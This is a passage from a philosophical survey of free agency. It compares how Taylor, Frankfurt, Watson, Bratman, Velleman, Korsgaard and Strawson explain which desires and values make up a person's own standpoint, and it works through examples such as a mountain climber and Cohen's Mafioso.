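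*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a day at the beach. If I choose vanilla ice cream over strawberry because I feel like it, without judging vanilla the worthier flavour, I have made a weak evaluation. If I then drop the ice cream to save a drowning child because I think saving a life matters more than enjoying myself, whatever I happen to feel like, I have made a strong evaluation. Strong evaluations use contrasts such as higher and lower, noble and base, or profound and superficial. "Strong" here doesn't refer to the force of a desire. A person can have a very strong desire that she disapproves of, as Laitinen points out in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*.

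Taylor called someone who makes only weak evaluations a simple weigher. Such a person can be patient and far-sighted, giving up lunch to swim or putting off a holiday to afford a better one. He can even have second-order volitions. The smoker who is after her employer's bonus may want a certain desire to move her, but she has no view about whether smoking is beneath her. Frankfurt would not call her a wanton, but Taylor would say she still lacks the kind of evaluation that matters most.

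The simple weigher also has fewer words to explain his preferences. He can say that he likes one thing more than another, but not much about why it is better. Taylor's example was a man trying to stop overeating. He might see his problem as a matter of self-respect and be ashamed of having so little self-control. Or someone might persuade him that it is only a matter of health and of how much pleasure he will get in the long run. His struggle would then be a different one, even though he may eat the same amount.

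Two holidays conflict when a person has time for only one, and a longer break would remove the conflict. But no change in circumstances would let someone be both brave and cowardly in the same act, because people understand courage partly by contrast with cowardice. Taylor thought that people need such contrasts to say what kind of person they want to be. Transit's *Charles Taylor* quotes him as saying that our identity "is defined by our fundamental evaluations".

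In an interview that Meijer quotes, Taylor suggested something like a test. People may not care if they lose their preference for an ice cream, but hardly anyone would want to lose their concern about other people being tortured, because they do not regard that concern as just one of their preferences.

The test does not separate the cases as neatly as Taylor needed. Watson's diners would also be sorry to lose their appetite, though few of them think that enjoying dinner is noble. Laitinen found a related problem in Taylor's own examples of weak evaluation, which include choosing between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. Exhilaration and relaxation are both good, whether or not anyone desires them. By contrast, a choice to spend the holiday in a wasteland wiggling one's toes in the mud would be hard even to understand. Laitinen concluded that strong evaluations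 differ only in degree from preferences based on small values such as relaxation, and differ in kind only from preferences based on nothing but desire. If so, a pure simple weigher is even stranger than he seems, because most ordinary preferences already involve some view about what is good.

### Choosing one's values from nothing

Taylor's insistence on worth put him at odds with Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre had described a young man in occupied France who could either stay with his mother, who depended on him, or leave to join the Free French forces. Sartre thought no principle could settle what the man should do. He had to choose, and by choosing he would decide what mattered. Taylor called this radical choice, meaning a choice that rests on no reasons.

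Taylor replied that the young man is torn only because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he chooses. If he had created these claims by choosing them, he could end his dilemma by declaring one void. He could also make buying an ice cream an agonising dilemma by deciding that it was one. Neither seems possible. And if nothing mattered to him until he chose, he would be picking an option for no reason, and it is hard to see why that would be agonising or admirable.

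A defender of Sartre can concede that the young man does not create the two claims but still say that he decides which weighs more. This view is much more plausible, and Taylor's argument does not refute it. But it allows a person to choose only between things that already matter to him, so such choices can't be the origin of all his values.

Taylor later regretted the word "evaluation" because, according to Meijer, he worried that it made values sound like the products of an activity. He held that people experience a strong evaluation as a response to something whose worth does not depend on their wanting it, and by 2011 he was arguing that people who respond this way are claiming that their response is true. They can therefore be mistaken. A weak evaluation, such as my preference for vanilla today, can't be mistaken in this way, because the value of vanilla consists only in my feeling like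 it.

If people don't choose their deepest values, why should they be responsible for them? Taylor's answer was that these values begin as an unclear sense of what is important, which people then try to put into words. Their descriptions can be wrong, and they also change the sense they describe. For example, a woman who has looked after her brother for years and called it loyalty may start to wonder whether she was really afraid of living alone. If she decides that she was, her feelings about him will probably change. Taylor held people responsible for whether they re-examine their values, because they can always do so.

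She has no neutral standard for examining her idea of loyalty. She can only examine it using her other convictions, some of which may be part of the problem, and try to stay open to a better description. Christine Korsgaard later offered another account of how people can examine their values from their own point of view.

### Does this ask too much of ordinary people?

Taylor claimed that strong evaluation is essential to full human agency, and Owen Flanagan thought this made people out to be more intellectual and more moral than they are. In passages from *Self Expressions* (1996) that Meijer discusses, Flanagan pointed out that everybody sometimes behaves wantonly, for instance by scratching an itch, and that even people who do a lot of ethical evaluation plan their vacations much as a sensible weak evaluator would. He did not think anyone was a pure strong evaluator, and he doubted that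 there was a clear line between strong and weak evaluators.

Taylor's defenders have answered parts of this criticism fairly easily. Ruth Abbey replied that Taylor never said every choice involves strong evaluation. Nicholas Smith replied that Flanagan took "moral" too narrowly, since Taylor had said that judgments of worth can be aesthetic, among other things. A pianist who refuses to play a tasteless arrangement may be evaluating strongly without thinking it wicked.

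Flanagan foresaw a difficulty with reading Taylor so broadly. A woman who is convinced that her clothes or social class are superior would also count as a strong evaluator. Meijer accepts this, and Taylor's defenders probably have to accept it too. Strong evaluators can have foolish or nasty values. Unlike the simple weigher, the snob thinks her standards are correct and so could discover that they are not.

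Laitinen has the best answer to the charge of over-intellectualising, which is that strong evaluations can be implicit and need not be very articulate or reflective. The fisherman might be deeply ashamed if he passed another boat in trouble, though he could not explain why. His shame would show that he thinks some ways of acting are beneath him, which on this reading makes him a strong evaluator.

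But Taylor credited the strong evaluator with an articulacy and depth that the simple weigher lacks. If a man can be a strong evaluator without saying or thinking anything about what he values, then strong evaluation is no longer clearly a matter of examining oneself. The fisherman's case makes it hard for Taylor to claim both that nearly everyone evaluates strongly and that strong evaluation takes articulate reflection. A compromise would be to require only that the fisherman be able to put his shame into words if pressed.

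Meijer also defends Taylor by saying that Taylor invented the weak evaluator to show what would be missing if people did not evaluate strongly, not to describe a real type of person. This answers Flanagan's complaint about the two types, but it makes Taylor's claim harder to test, because nobody could find a weak evaluator and ask whether he was a full agent. Laitinen's *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) makes the claim more specific. On his reading, a person capable of strong evaluation who lost her whole framework of values would fall into a frightening crisis, so someone who lost it and carried on contentedly would be evidence against Taylor.

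Paul Johnston thought strong evaluation was avoidable. A person who rejects ethics altogether still has preferences, forms intentions and makes choices. If she wants to be famous, she can judge her other desires by that goal while regarding it as just a disposition she happens to have. One can reply, following Laitinen, that people may be strong evaluators even if their theories deny it. A student who argues that all values are just preferences may still feel wronged, not just thwarted, when a friend betrays him. But Johnston seems right that a creature with only preferences could act intentionally. So Taylor's claim has to be about some fuller kind of agency, and he needs a reason to think that freedom or responsibility requires it.

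### Watson's second thoughts

Watson came to think his own account was too rationalistic. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he admitted that he had confused valuing something with judging it good. A person can judge something good without caring about it. She can also wholeheartedly do something she does not think best, because it is fun or thrilling, and not regret it.

A father of two small children might keep climbing dangerous mountains even though he has thought about it calmly and believes it would be best, all things considered, to stop. He climbs wholeheartedly. He is nothing like the hand-washer, and he isn't trying and failing to resist temptation either. On the 1975 account, his climbing doesn't come from his values. Yet most people who knew him would say it expresses who he is better than almost anything else he does.

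Watson could have defended his earlier account by denying that the climber really thinks it best to stop. The climber might only mean that a prudent man would stop, or that his wife would like him to. Some people who talk this way surely mean no more than that. But if we insist that this is true of everyone who talks this way and acts wholeheartedly, then "what a person values" just means "what he does wholeheartedly", and his judgments no longer explain anything. Watson saw that he needed an account of valuing that was neither trivial nor overly rationalistic, and he did not claim to have one. If valuing is closer to caring than to judging, his view becomes much closer to Frankfurt's.

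### Three verdicts on the climber

Frankfurt would ask which desire the climber wants to be moved by. The climber is happy to be moved by his love of the mountains, so on Frankfurt's view he climbs of his own free will. His will is also free if he could have made his concern for his children his will instead. His belief that it would be better to stay at home makes no difference unless it leads him to want a different desire to move him.

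For Watson in 1975, that belief is the most important fact about the climber. When he sets off up the mountain, he acts against his own considered standpoint. If his love of climbing would have defeated any attempt to stay at home, he is unfree, however much he enjoys the climb. If he could have stayed, he is acting freely but against his values. By 1987, Watson would no longer have said that the climber must be at odds with himself.

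Taylor would want to know how the climber describes what he is doing. If he thinks only that a weekend on the mountain is more enjoyable than one at home, he is treating the risk of leaving two children without a father as just another disadvantage to weigh, and Taylor would find him shallow. If instead he calls it courage and his wife calls it vanity, Taylor would say that he may be wrong and is responsible for asking himself whether he is. Frankfurt would consider a man who is moved by vanity, and wants to be, as free as one who is moved by courage. Watson would ask the climber to judge honestly whether to go, but would not require him to settle whether his motive is courage or vanity.

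## What gives the higher attitude authority to speak for the agent?

On Frankfurt's view, the climber climbs of his own free will because he wants his love of the mountains to move him. But he also wants to see his children grow up, and Frankfurt has to explain why the first desire represents the climber's own position and the second does not.

The obvious explanation for the higher attitude's authority is that it is about the agent's other desires. Watson objected that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding one to an inner conflict merely increases "the number of contenders".

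Frankfurt therefore faces a dilemma. If a second-order desire can represent the climber without any support, it is unclear why a first-order desire can't do so too. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire needs the support of a fourth-order one, and the series never reaches a desire whose authority doesn't depend on another.

A desire doesn't seem to gain authority to speak for the agent just by being about another desire. In *Free Will XII*, Holton borrows Jeanette Kennett's example of a woman who wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. Her wish is a second-order desire, but we hardly learn more about who she is from it than from her indifference to strawberries.

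Irving Thalberg (1978) and Marilyn Friedman (1986) developed this side of the objection. Thalberg asked why a person's second-order attitudes should always be more genuinely hers than her first-order ones. Friedman was concerned with people whose upbringing gave them their highest principles. A woman who learned as a girl that wives should defer to their husbands may still endorse deference whenever she reflects on it, even if deferring has frustrated her for years. In Frankfurt's hierarchy, her principles can count against her frustration, but Friedman thought that the reverse should also be possible.

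Frankfurt therefore needs to show where the series of higher-order desires ends and why the last attitude in it has authority. Showing where it ends is much easier. A woman who falls asleep while wondering what she really wants has stopped forming higher-order desires, but that does not make her last thought her considered view.

### Decisive commitment and the checked sum

Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" prevent people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a decisive commitment to a first-order desire could end the series without being arbitrary, because it "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, there is no longer any point in asking whether he wants to want this.

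Watson replied that a decisive commitment *is* arbitrary if it just means refusing to move to a higher order of desire. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper similarly asks what non-arbitrary grounds anyone could have for giving a desire of any order the authority to judge the desires below it. A person's decision to stop questioning her motives does not determine whether the questions are good ones.

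Frankfurt (1987) conceded that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that it was arbitrary, in a reply that Peeters (2016) examines in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He compared it to checking a sum. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a column of receipts twice and gets 412 both times. She could keep checking, and arithmetic has no rule for when to stop. If she stops because she is bored, her stopping point is arbitrary. But she has a good reason to stop if she is confident that every further check would agree, or if the small remaining chance of a mistake is not worth another hour. Her confidence also covers the checks she will never make, which is roughly what Frankfurt had meant by saying that a commitment resounds.

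A woman might ask herself whether she wants ambition to govern her working life, find no conflict about it, and expect to find none if she thought about it longer. Frankfurt held that if she then decides that she does want this, she makes the desire fully her own.

This account explains well how reflection can end when nothing is left to settle. Holton objects that it doesn't fit a person who is still in conflict. The bookkeeper's total is right or wrong whatever she decides, but someone with two opposed desires seems to end the conflict by embracing one of them, and he can't check that choice against a correct answer.

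Frankfurt described a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on a recent success and notices that he also has a jealous desire to injure him. The man rejects the jealous desire altogether, rather than ranking it second, to satisfy later if he has time. The jealousy may persist, but he has taken sides against it, as the unwilling addict does with his craving.

Holton points out that Frankfurt never analysed this choice in terms of desires, so he had abandoned the Hobbesian project of explaining freedom by them. This matters because it is not clear that decisions always belong to the people who make them. A person can make a decision half-heartedly, or discover afterwards that she made it out of spite. Watson's question about what gives a second-order desire the authority to speak for the agent then applies to the decision too.

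Siding with a desire can also be a form of self-deception. Peeters adapts Frankfurt's example to a student who is jealous of a rival's higher grade and decides to congratulate him. The student may be choosing the motive he would like other people to see. Velleman had made a more general form of this criticism, using Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought that trying to disown the hatred made the Rat Man ill, and that Frankfurt recommended much the same thing as a cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, while a person who rejects a desire in his sense may remain fully aware of it. This answers the charge that he recommends repression, but it helps less with the student, who knows he is jealous and may still be wrong to think that the jealousy isn't really his.

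### Satisfaction, and the trouble with being tired

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried to end the series of higher-order desires without relying on any further act or attitude. He now held that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. He defined satisfaction as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" her condition.

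The woman who returned the lost wallet wants honesty to move her, and she has no inclination to change this. To be satisfied with the attitude, she doesn't have to believe it is good or intend to keep it, and she might even accept an improvement. Her satisfaction is not a further attitude that she would also have to be satisfied with, so the regress does not begin.

Michael Bratman objected that people can lack any inclination to change because they are exhausted or depressed. A man who has nursed his dying wife for two years may go along with whatever desire is strongest because he has no energy to want anything different. By Frankfurt's definition he could be satisfied with his attitudes, but he would probably say that he had stopped caring about anything. In Frankfurt's 1971 account, fatigue only kept people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but under this definition it would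 help determine what they stand for. According to Peeters, Velleman also brought up depression and added that people usually regard it as alien to them.

Frankfurt had a partial defence. He required that the absence of any inclination to change come from the person's understanding of her own condition, and not be "wantonly unselfconscious". Peeters asks how an absence could be reflective, and Frankfurt does seem to face a dilemma. If the person has to examine her attitudes and approve of them, her approval is one more attitude, and the regress returns. If she only has to examine them and feel no wish to change them, a depressed man can do that too, since many depressed people understand their own condition very well.

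James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the satisfaction account fails because it relies on people's attitudes towards their own desires, and he proposes an objective test instead. Such a test would end the regress, but it could find that a desire belongs to someone who sincerely disowns it. Frankfurt wanted to deny that this could happen, but it is roughly what Peeters believes about the jealous student.

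### Caring and what a person cannot bring herself to do

From the 1980s on, Frankfurt also relied on the idea of caring. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, would try to sustain her interest if it began to fade, and feels its losses as her own. The climber easily meets these conditions, but the exhausted husband does not, because he would do nothing to keep his desires alive. So an account based on caring excludes at least some of the cases that were problems for the account based on satisfaction.

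Frankfurt thought that caring can also limit what people are able to will. He imagined a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the time comes that she cannot go through with it. He called this volitional necessity. The unwilling addict can't do otherwise either, but he wants to overcome his craving, whereas the mother is unwilling to overcome her inability, even though she still sees the case for adoption. Frankfurt concluded that her own will stops her.

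He thought that people discover such limits rather than choose them, and that the limits then make up a large part of who they are. If so, the regress ends in a fact about the person that she can't change at will and doesn't want to change.

The second half of this formula matters most, since without it the mother would be in the addict's position. But her having no wish to change looks very much like satisfaction, so the old difficulty is reduced but not removed. Friedman's difficulty also remains, because the wife who learned to defer might find it just as impossible to defy her husband, and just as unthinkable to want to. Frankfurt could accept that deference is now part of who she is, but it is harder to accept that her inability to defy him makes her deference a good example of self-government.

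Frankfurt may have been addressing a different question in his later papers. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of his work, noticed that Frankfurt first asks which desires are a person's own, as a precondition for judging her morally, and later examines wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. A man who slashes his neighbour's tyres does not seem any less to blame because he was ambivalent about revenge. Greenspan likewise thinks wholeheartedness works better as a requirement of free will than of responsibility.

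### Bratman's policy against vengeance

Bratman looked for the missing authority in the way people plan. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he began by observing that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and think of themselves as carrying out long-term projects. A policy is an intention that covers a kind of occasion, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. Bratman used the term "self-governing policy" for a standing intention to treat a certain desire as a reason when deciding what to do, or to give it no weight.

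Suppose a head teacher once spent two years getting even with a colleague and hated what it did to her. She adopted a policy of giving no weight to vengeful desires. Now a man who used to take the credit for her work has applied for a job at her school, and she would love to see him fail. She compares his teaching and references with those of the other candidate. She knows that she wants to hurt him, but she does not count this as any reason not to hire him.

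A woman who merely wished that she were less vengeful might instead let her resentment count for a little and trust her sense of fairness to outweigh it. When one candidate is clearly better, both women make the same choice. But if the candidates are equally good, even a little resentment would lose the man the job, whereas the woman with the policy would have to toss a coin.

If the head teacher rejects him out of spite after a bad day, Bratman would say she has acted against her own standpoint. Her policy has more authority than her spite because it connects her decisions over time. When she applies it this week, she is following through on something she settled years ago and expects to stand by in future. Philosophers who follow John Locke think that psychological connections like these make someone the same person over time. An attitude that helps to connect a person's life in this way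 has some claim to represent her, even without a higher attitude that endorses it.

A grudge can also last for thirty years and shape a life as thoroughly as a policy does. Bratman can reply that a grudge only persists, while a policy settles how the person will deliberate and connects each later decision to the ones before it. But a man with a settled policy of repaying every insult would still be acting from his own standpoint when he took revenge. Bratman was asking what an agent's standpoint is, not whether it is a good one.

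Bratman kept something like satisfaction by requiring that a policy not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies. But he did not make the absence of conflict the source of authority. Even if the exhausted husband has no conflicting policies, his lack of conflict gives no attitude the authority to speak for him unless some policy guides his deliberation.

A stale policy is more of a problem. Suppose an accountant decided at twenty to give no weight to her wish to paint. The policy has organised her life for thirty years, but lately it has felt like somebody else's rule, although she has adopted no policy against it. If organising a life is enough to give a policy authority, hers still has it. Bratman could reply that she has begun to reopen the question and so is no longer fully committed. But then the policy's authority depends partly on what she now thinks of it, as well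 as on how it has organised her life.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman returned to Sartre's young man to explain why connections over time matter so much. Suppose the young man decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind without any new information and decides to join the Free French. Each decision rests on something he values, and he thinks neither value outweighs the other. On Bratman's account, he governs himself on both occasions, but less well over the whole period than if he had kept to his first decision.

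Bratman considered arguing for this from the function of intentions, which is to settle practical questions so that people can build on the answers, but he admitted that the argument is inconclusive. Perhaps plans have the function of holding a life together only while the planner thinks the reasons strongly favour them, and the young man never thought that.

Bratman's preferred argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their smaller plans to each other. Similarly, a woman might decide in the morning how she will handle difficult questions at an interview that evening. In the morning she intends to act through the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit the morning's plan, as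 if she were acting together with her earlier self. Bratman did not think the two selves have made a bargain, as some philosophers have suggested, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

The comparison helps show why people value continuity. It is less clear whether the young man governs himself any less by changing his mind, since he might have discovered where he stood only on the second day. Bratman allowed that a sensible change of mind in light of new reasons need not be a failure, and that sticking to the old plan would then be mere stubbornness. He also allowed that a higher plan, such as a plan to respect the duties of loyalty, could survive the change. But the young man has no new reasons, and Bratman still counted his change of mind against him.

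### Velleman and the severed friendship

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman described a man who meets an old friend to clear up a small disagreement. The friend makes some careless remarks, the man's replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking it over later, the man realises that in the weeks before the meeting his accumulated grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharper.

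His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused his behaviour, without compulsion. Yet he may feel that he neither made the decision nor carried it out. He might say that it was his resentment speaking and not him.

Velleman used this case against what he called the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. The quarrel fits this story, but the man seems to have been only the place where these events happened. Adding that a person must identify with his desire doesn't help without an explanation of what identification is. Identification can't be just any higher attitude, because a man may feel as detached from that attitude as from his resentment. Velleman thought people could also be detached from the values that Watson relied on, since they sometimes recoil from their own materialism or sense of sin.

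Velleman proposed identifying what an agent *does* when things go well, and then looking for a mental state that does it. An agent considers the motives competing to move him, asks which of them gives him better reason to act, and reinforces that motive. Velleman concluded that one desire can do this, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If the man had looked at his grievances, judged that they were good enough reasons to end the friendship, and ended it partly out of a desire to do what he had reason to do, then he would have ended it himself, even if the friends had exchanged exactly the same words.

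This desire also stops the regress, which no ordinary desire could do. Suppose a cautious woman worries that she is too governed by reasons and ought to be more spontaneous. To assess the worry, she asks what reasons there are to be spontaneous, and so relies on the very desire she wanted to assess. She can lose the desire, for instance by falling into a stupor, but she can't disown it while she is still thinking about what to do.

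Elijah Millgram sees Velleman and Bratman as both looking for a state that the agent cannot or does not disavow. He finds Bratman's policies thoughtful and plausible, but says that Velleman's solution strikes everyone as "wacko". In Velleman's later work, as Ward explains it, an agent is a system with a drive to act in ways that make sense to itself. Most people would not list this among the things they want, but they may notice it when they walk into the kitchen and cannot remember why.

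A more serious difficulty is that "a desire to act for reasons" could mean a desire to act for *some* reason or a desire to act for the *best* reasons. Someone could hardly lose the first desire without ceasing to be an agent. But the man who takes a third slice of cake against his better judgment satisfies it, since the taste is a reason, so it can't be what strengthens his motive to refrain. The second desire could strengthen that motive, but people seem able to lose it for an evening and still eat the cake intentionally.

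The desire to do what one has reason to do is also the same in everybody. A swindler and a nurse may both have it. The desire may explain how an action comes to be a person's own, but we learn little from it about what that person stands for, which is what we wanted to know when we asked whether the climber's love of the mountains or his concern for his children represents him.

Jennifer Hornsby thinks Velleman should not have accepted the standard story. In *Agency and Alienation*, she imagines Jane, who gets a complete account of the nerve impulses involved in raising an arm, but one that never mentions a human being. However well Jane understands the account, she will not find anyone in it raising an arm. Hornsby thinks the standard story loses the agent in the same way, by replacing a woman who does something for a reason with a pair of states that cause a movement. If we start from human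 beings who have the power to move their arms, we don't need to search among their mental states for one that can stand in for them.

Hornsby may well be right about this, and Velleman's man surely did shout at his friend. But the man can still ask whether he stands by what he shouted. Hornsby accepts that people are estranged from some of their actions, and we could drop the standard story and still not know which of a person's attitudes determine where he stands.

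### What each answer takes for granted

| Where the series ends | Does this stop the regress? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive commitment (Frankfurt, 1971) | Only by declining to go on | A firm enough commitment makes a desire one's own |
| A decision once reflection finds no conflict (Frankfurt, 1987) | Yes, if no conflict remains | The decision itself belongs to the person |
| Satisfaction (Frankfurt, 1992) | Yes, since it is not a further attitude | Having no inclination to change shows where a person stands |
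| Caring and volitional necessity (Frankfurt) | Yes, at what she can't bring herself to oppose | Limits that she does not want to overcome are part of her will |
| Self-governing policies (Bratman) | Yes, since their role gives them authority | An agent's standpoint depends on what holds her life together over time |
| The desire to act for reasons (Velleman) | Yes, since any review of it relies on it | Whatever plays the agent's part in deliberation can count as the agent |

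Watson's values avoid the regress of ever higher-order desires because they concern actions and ways of living instead of desires. But Piper points out that if reason and desire are separate sources of motivation, it is an open question which *should* prevail. Watson assumed reason should, and the wholehearted climber was one of the cases that later made this hard to believe.

Bratman's answer seems the best of these for identifying what a particular person stands for. Policies differ from person to person, unlike the desire to act for reasons, and exhaustion alone can't produce a policy. Still, every answer that stops the regress does so at something the person has not endorsed from any higher level. The head teacher, for example, may never have asked whether she wants to be someone whose policies hold her life together.

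Free agency cannot require a person to have evaluated every attitude she acts from, because no one could do that. And if some attitudes can belong to a person without her endorsement, the fisherman may claim that his love of the sea is one of them. It has lasted all his life, he would not want to lose it, and he has arranged everything else around it. Bratman could answer that the fisherman needs at least an implicit policy of treating this love as a reason, but he probably has one, since he gets up at four every morning to go fishing.

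## How can people decide who to be using the values they already have?

A lawyer going through a dead client's papers finds a will that nobody else has seen. An earlier will left all his money to medical research, but this one, which is valid, leaves it to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it, and she knows she would despise herself if she did. But she has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice only because it usually does harm, and this injustice would do good. So she begins to doubt that her disapproval is a reason to leave the will alone.

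Christine Korsgaard described this case in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and saw no reason for the lawyer's doubts to end there. If the lawyer now feels drawn to whatever is most useful, she can also ask whether being useful is a reason to do something. She can only answer by relying on something else she cares about, which she can question too.

### Korsgaard on practical identity

Korsgaard thought that other animals simply act on their desires. Once a person turns her attention to a desire, it no longer settles what she will do, and she has to decide whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard held that it does if the person approves of it on reflection. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement.

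A person deciding whether to act on a desire needs some standard for approving of it. Korsgaard took her answer from Kant, who thought that a free will cannot get its principle from outside itself, and counted a person's desires as outside. A will with no principle would choose for no reason. Kant concluded that the only requirement on a free will is to act on principles it could adopt as laws. Korsgaard admitted that this does not settle whom the law has to cover. Someone could make it a law to follow each desire as it comes, or to serve their own interests over their whole life. They reach morality only if they look for principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together.

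According to Korsgaard, the law people adopt depends on how they think of themselves. A practical identity is "a description under which you value yourself", such as friend, nurse or Catholic, and most people have a jumble of them. These identities give people reasons, and obligations come from what their identities forbid. For example, someone who values herself as a psychiatrist will not repeat what her patients tell her. People would rather die than betray an identity that matters enough to them.

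Frankfurt's wanton does not care which desire moves him. Korsgaard denied that an adult human being could be like this. She argued that a man who follows every desire as it arises must be acting on the principle that each one is a reason, and she counted his commitment to that principle as a second-order volition. This seems right for someone who has stepped back from his desires and decided to follow them anyway. It is less convincing for the fisherman, who has never stepped back. He could, but that doesn't show that he already has a principle.

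Practical identities do not end the questioning either, because a teacher can ask why being a teacher should matter. Korsgaard answered that a reflective animal needs reasons to act, and has them only if it values itself under some description. The teacher needs to value herself in this way because she is human, whatever her job. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, Korsgaard argued, she must also value her own humanity, and she could not give up that identity and still act.

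The teacher might reply, without mentioning her identity, that teaching matters because children need to learn to read. Korsgaard rejected such answers because they just assert that certain things are reasons, which is what the lawyer was questioning. But the teacher may be more certain that children need to learn to read than of any theory about where reasons come from.

Even if the teacher must value her own humanity, she might not have to value anyone else's. Korsgaard agreed that consistency alone can't require her to, since the teacher can admit that other people's humanity matters to them without valuing it herself. Korsgaard argued instead that reasons are public, as meanings are. Wittgenstein had argued that nobody could have a language only he could understand, and Korsgaard thought nobody could have purely private reasons either. Her case for morality depends heavily on this comparison.

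### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and has no interest in treating others as he would like them to treat him. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he is tempted to run, but he steels himself because he could not think of himself in the same way if he backed out. He has a practical identity and endorses it, so by Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to kill people.

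Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, because she thought endorsement creates obligations. But she said he ought to give up his role, because people should keep reflecting until they have nothing further to ask, and he has stopped too soon. If he had asked why strength and honour matter, he would have recognised the value of his own humanity, and then of his victims'. *Deep Reflection* (2016) also defends Korsgaard by arguing that the Mafioso has not reflected adequately.

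This reply is only as good as the argument about humanity. If that argument fails, the Mafioso could reflect for thirty years, make no mistake and still endorse his code. He would be a bad man, but he would have a clear view of who he wants to be and would live by it. His case therefore does more damage to the idea that reflection leads to morality than to the idea that reflection makes people free. (His family may have taught him the code, which raises a separate question about whether it is really his.)

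Cohen also objected that a law hardly binds someone who can repeal it. Korsgaard replied that the law binds that person until she repeals it, and that she can't change her mind without a reason. If she changed her mind with every impulse, she would never have made it up. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, finds this reply inadequate, because a person who creates reasons by adopting principles can always create a reason to change her principles. For example, a Mafioso who wanted to let an informer go could adopt a principle of sparing people on Thursdays.

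Velleman thinks that nobody can decide on the spot what will count as a reason for her. Her character and circumstances determine that, but her earlier choices helped form both, and her later choices can change them. He discusses a man, invented by Bernard Williams, who treats his wife badly and sees no reason to be nicer. Velleman allows that the man, as he is now, may have no such reason. But he presumably has some reason for staying married to her. His projects conflict, and he ought to resolve the conflict by changing his feelings or leaving the marriage, though either would take time.

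This is a believable account of how people use their values to change their values. The husband doesn't need a standard from outside his own life, because he can see that he is trying to live in two incompatible ways. But the account doesn't help with people whose values fit together well, and the Mafioso may be one of them.

### Who is to blame when someone acts badly?

Korsgaard connected doing wrong with losing one's identity, but Cohen thought this was a huge exaggeration. In a passage Downing quotes, Cohen remarked that he would still be himself if he gave nothing to help distant people who are dying. He might even think, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish".

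McDonald (2020), in *Kantian Responsibility and the Self*, thinks Korsgaard's account does not adequately allow for people to be responsible for wrong or imprudent actions. On his reading, she holds that following Kant's principles is what makes someone an agent. If a man cheats his sister out of her inheritance, he has failed to follow those principles, so it is unclear whether he was an agent who could be blamed.

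Korsgaard later answered that a bad action is a defective action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. On this view the man did act, so he can be blamed, but the amount of blame may be wrong. The more defective his action is, the less fully it is his, which suggests that he deserves less blame for a worse swindle, whereas people normally blame someone more. She could add that he is to blame for not thinking harder about what he was doing. His responsibility would then depend on an ability that he failed to use.

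Frankfurt's account, which McDonald had earlier recommended to Kantians, can explain this case. On this account, if the man wants his greed to move him, he acts of his own free will when he cheats his sister.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

Everyone in these cases starts with values. The lawyer needs something she already cares about to test her disapproval against, and the husband faces a conflict only because he already cares about his projects. Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that because people have to start with existing values, they can never be ultimately responsible for anything they do.

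Consider a salesman who lied all through his twenties. At thirty he decided to become honest, and he succeeded. At forty he tells a customer the truth about a car and loses the sale. Strawson's argument, applied to him, goes like this:

1. The actions that matter for free will are those that people do for reasons, and this is one of them.
2. What the salesman does for a reason depends on what he is like mentally.
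3. So if he is truly responsible for telling the truth, he must be truly responsible for what he is like mentally, at least in certain respects.
4. For that, he must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
5. He could only make such a choice if he already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals. Call these P1. Perhaps they included a dislike of being despised.
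6. So he must also be truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, he must have chosen P1 in a conscious and reasoned way.
8. To choose P1, he needed still earlier principles, P2.
9. The same is true of P2 and of whatever came before it, so he would have to complete an infinite series of choices.
10. Nobody can do that, so true moral responsibility is impossible.

Strawson accepted that people can change themselves, but he argued that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depends on what they were already like. Taylor held people responsible for whether they re-examine their values, but on Strawson's argument, whether they do so also depends on what they are already like.

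Strawson used "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to punish some people forever in hell and reward others forever in heaven. He thought most people believe they have it, whether or not they are religious. Suppose you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake, and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam. Whether to buy the cake or give the money away seems entirely up to you, and Strawson thought it would still seem that way even if you accepted every step of his argument.

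Korsgaard described a similar experience, in which a person who is deliberating feels as if something over and above all her desires chooses between them. She did not claim that this proves a separate self exists. Strawson argued that such a self would not help. Even if it stood apart from the salesman's character, it would still decide as it did because of the way it was, so he would have to be responsible for that too.

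### Kane's self-forming actions

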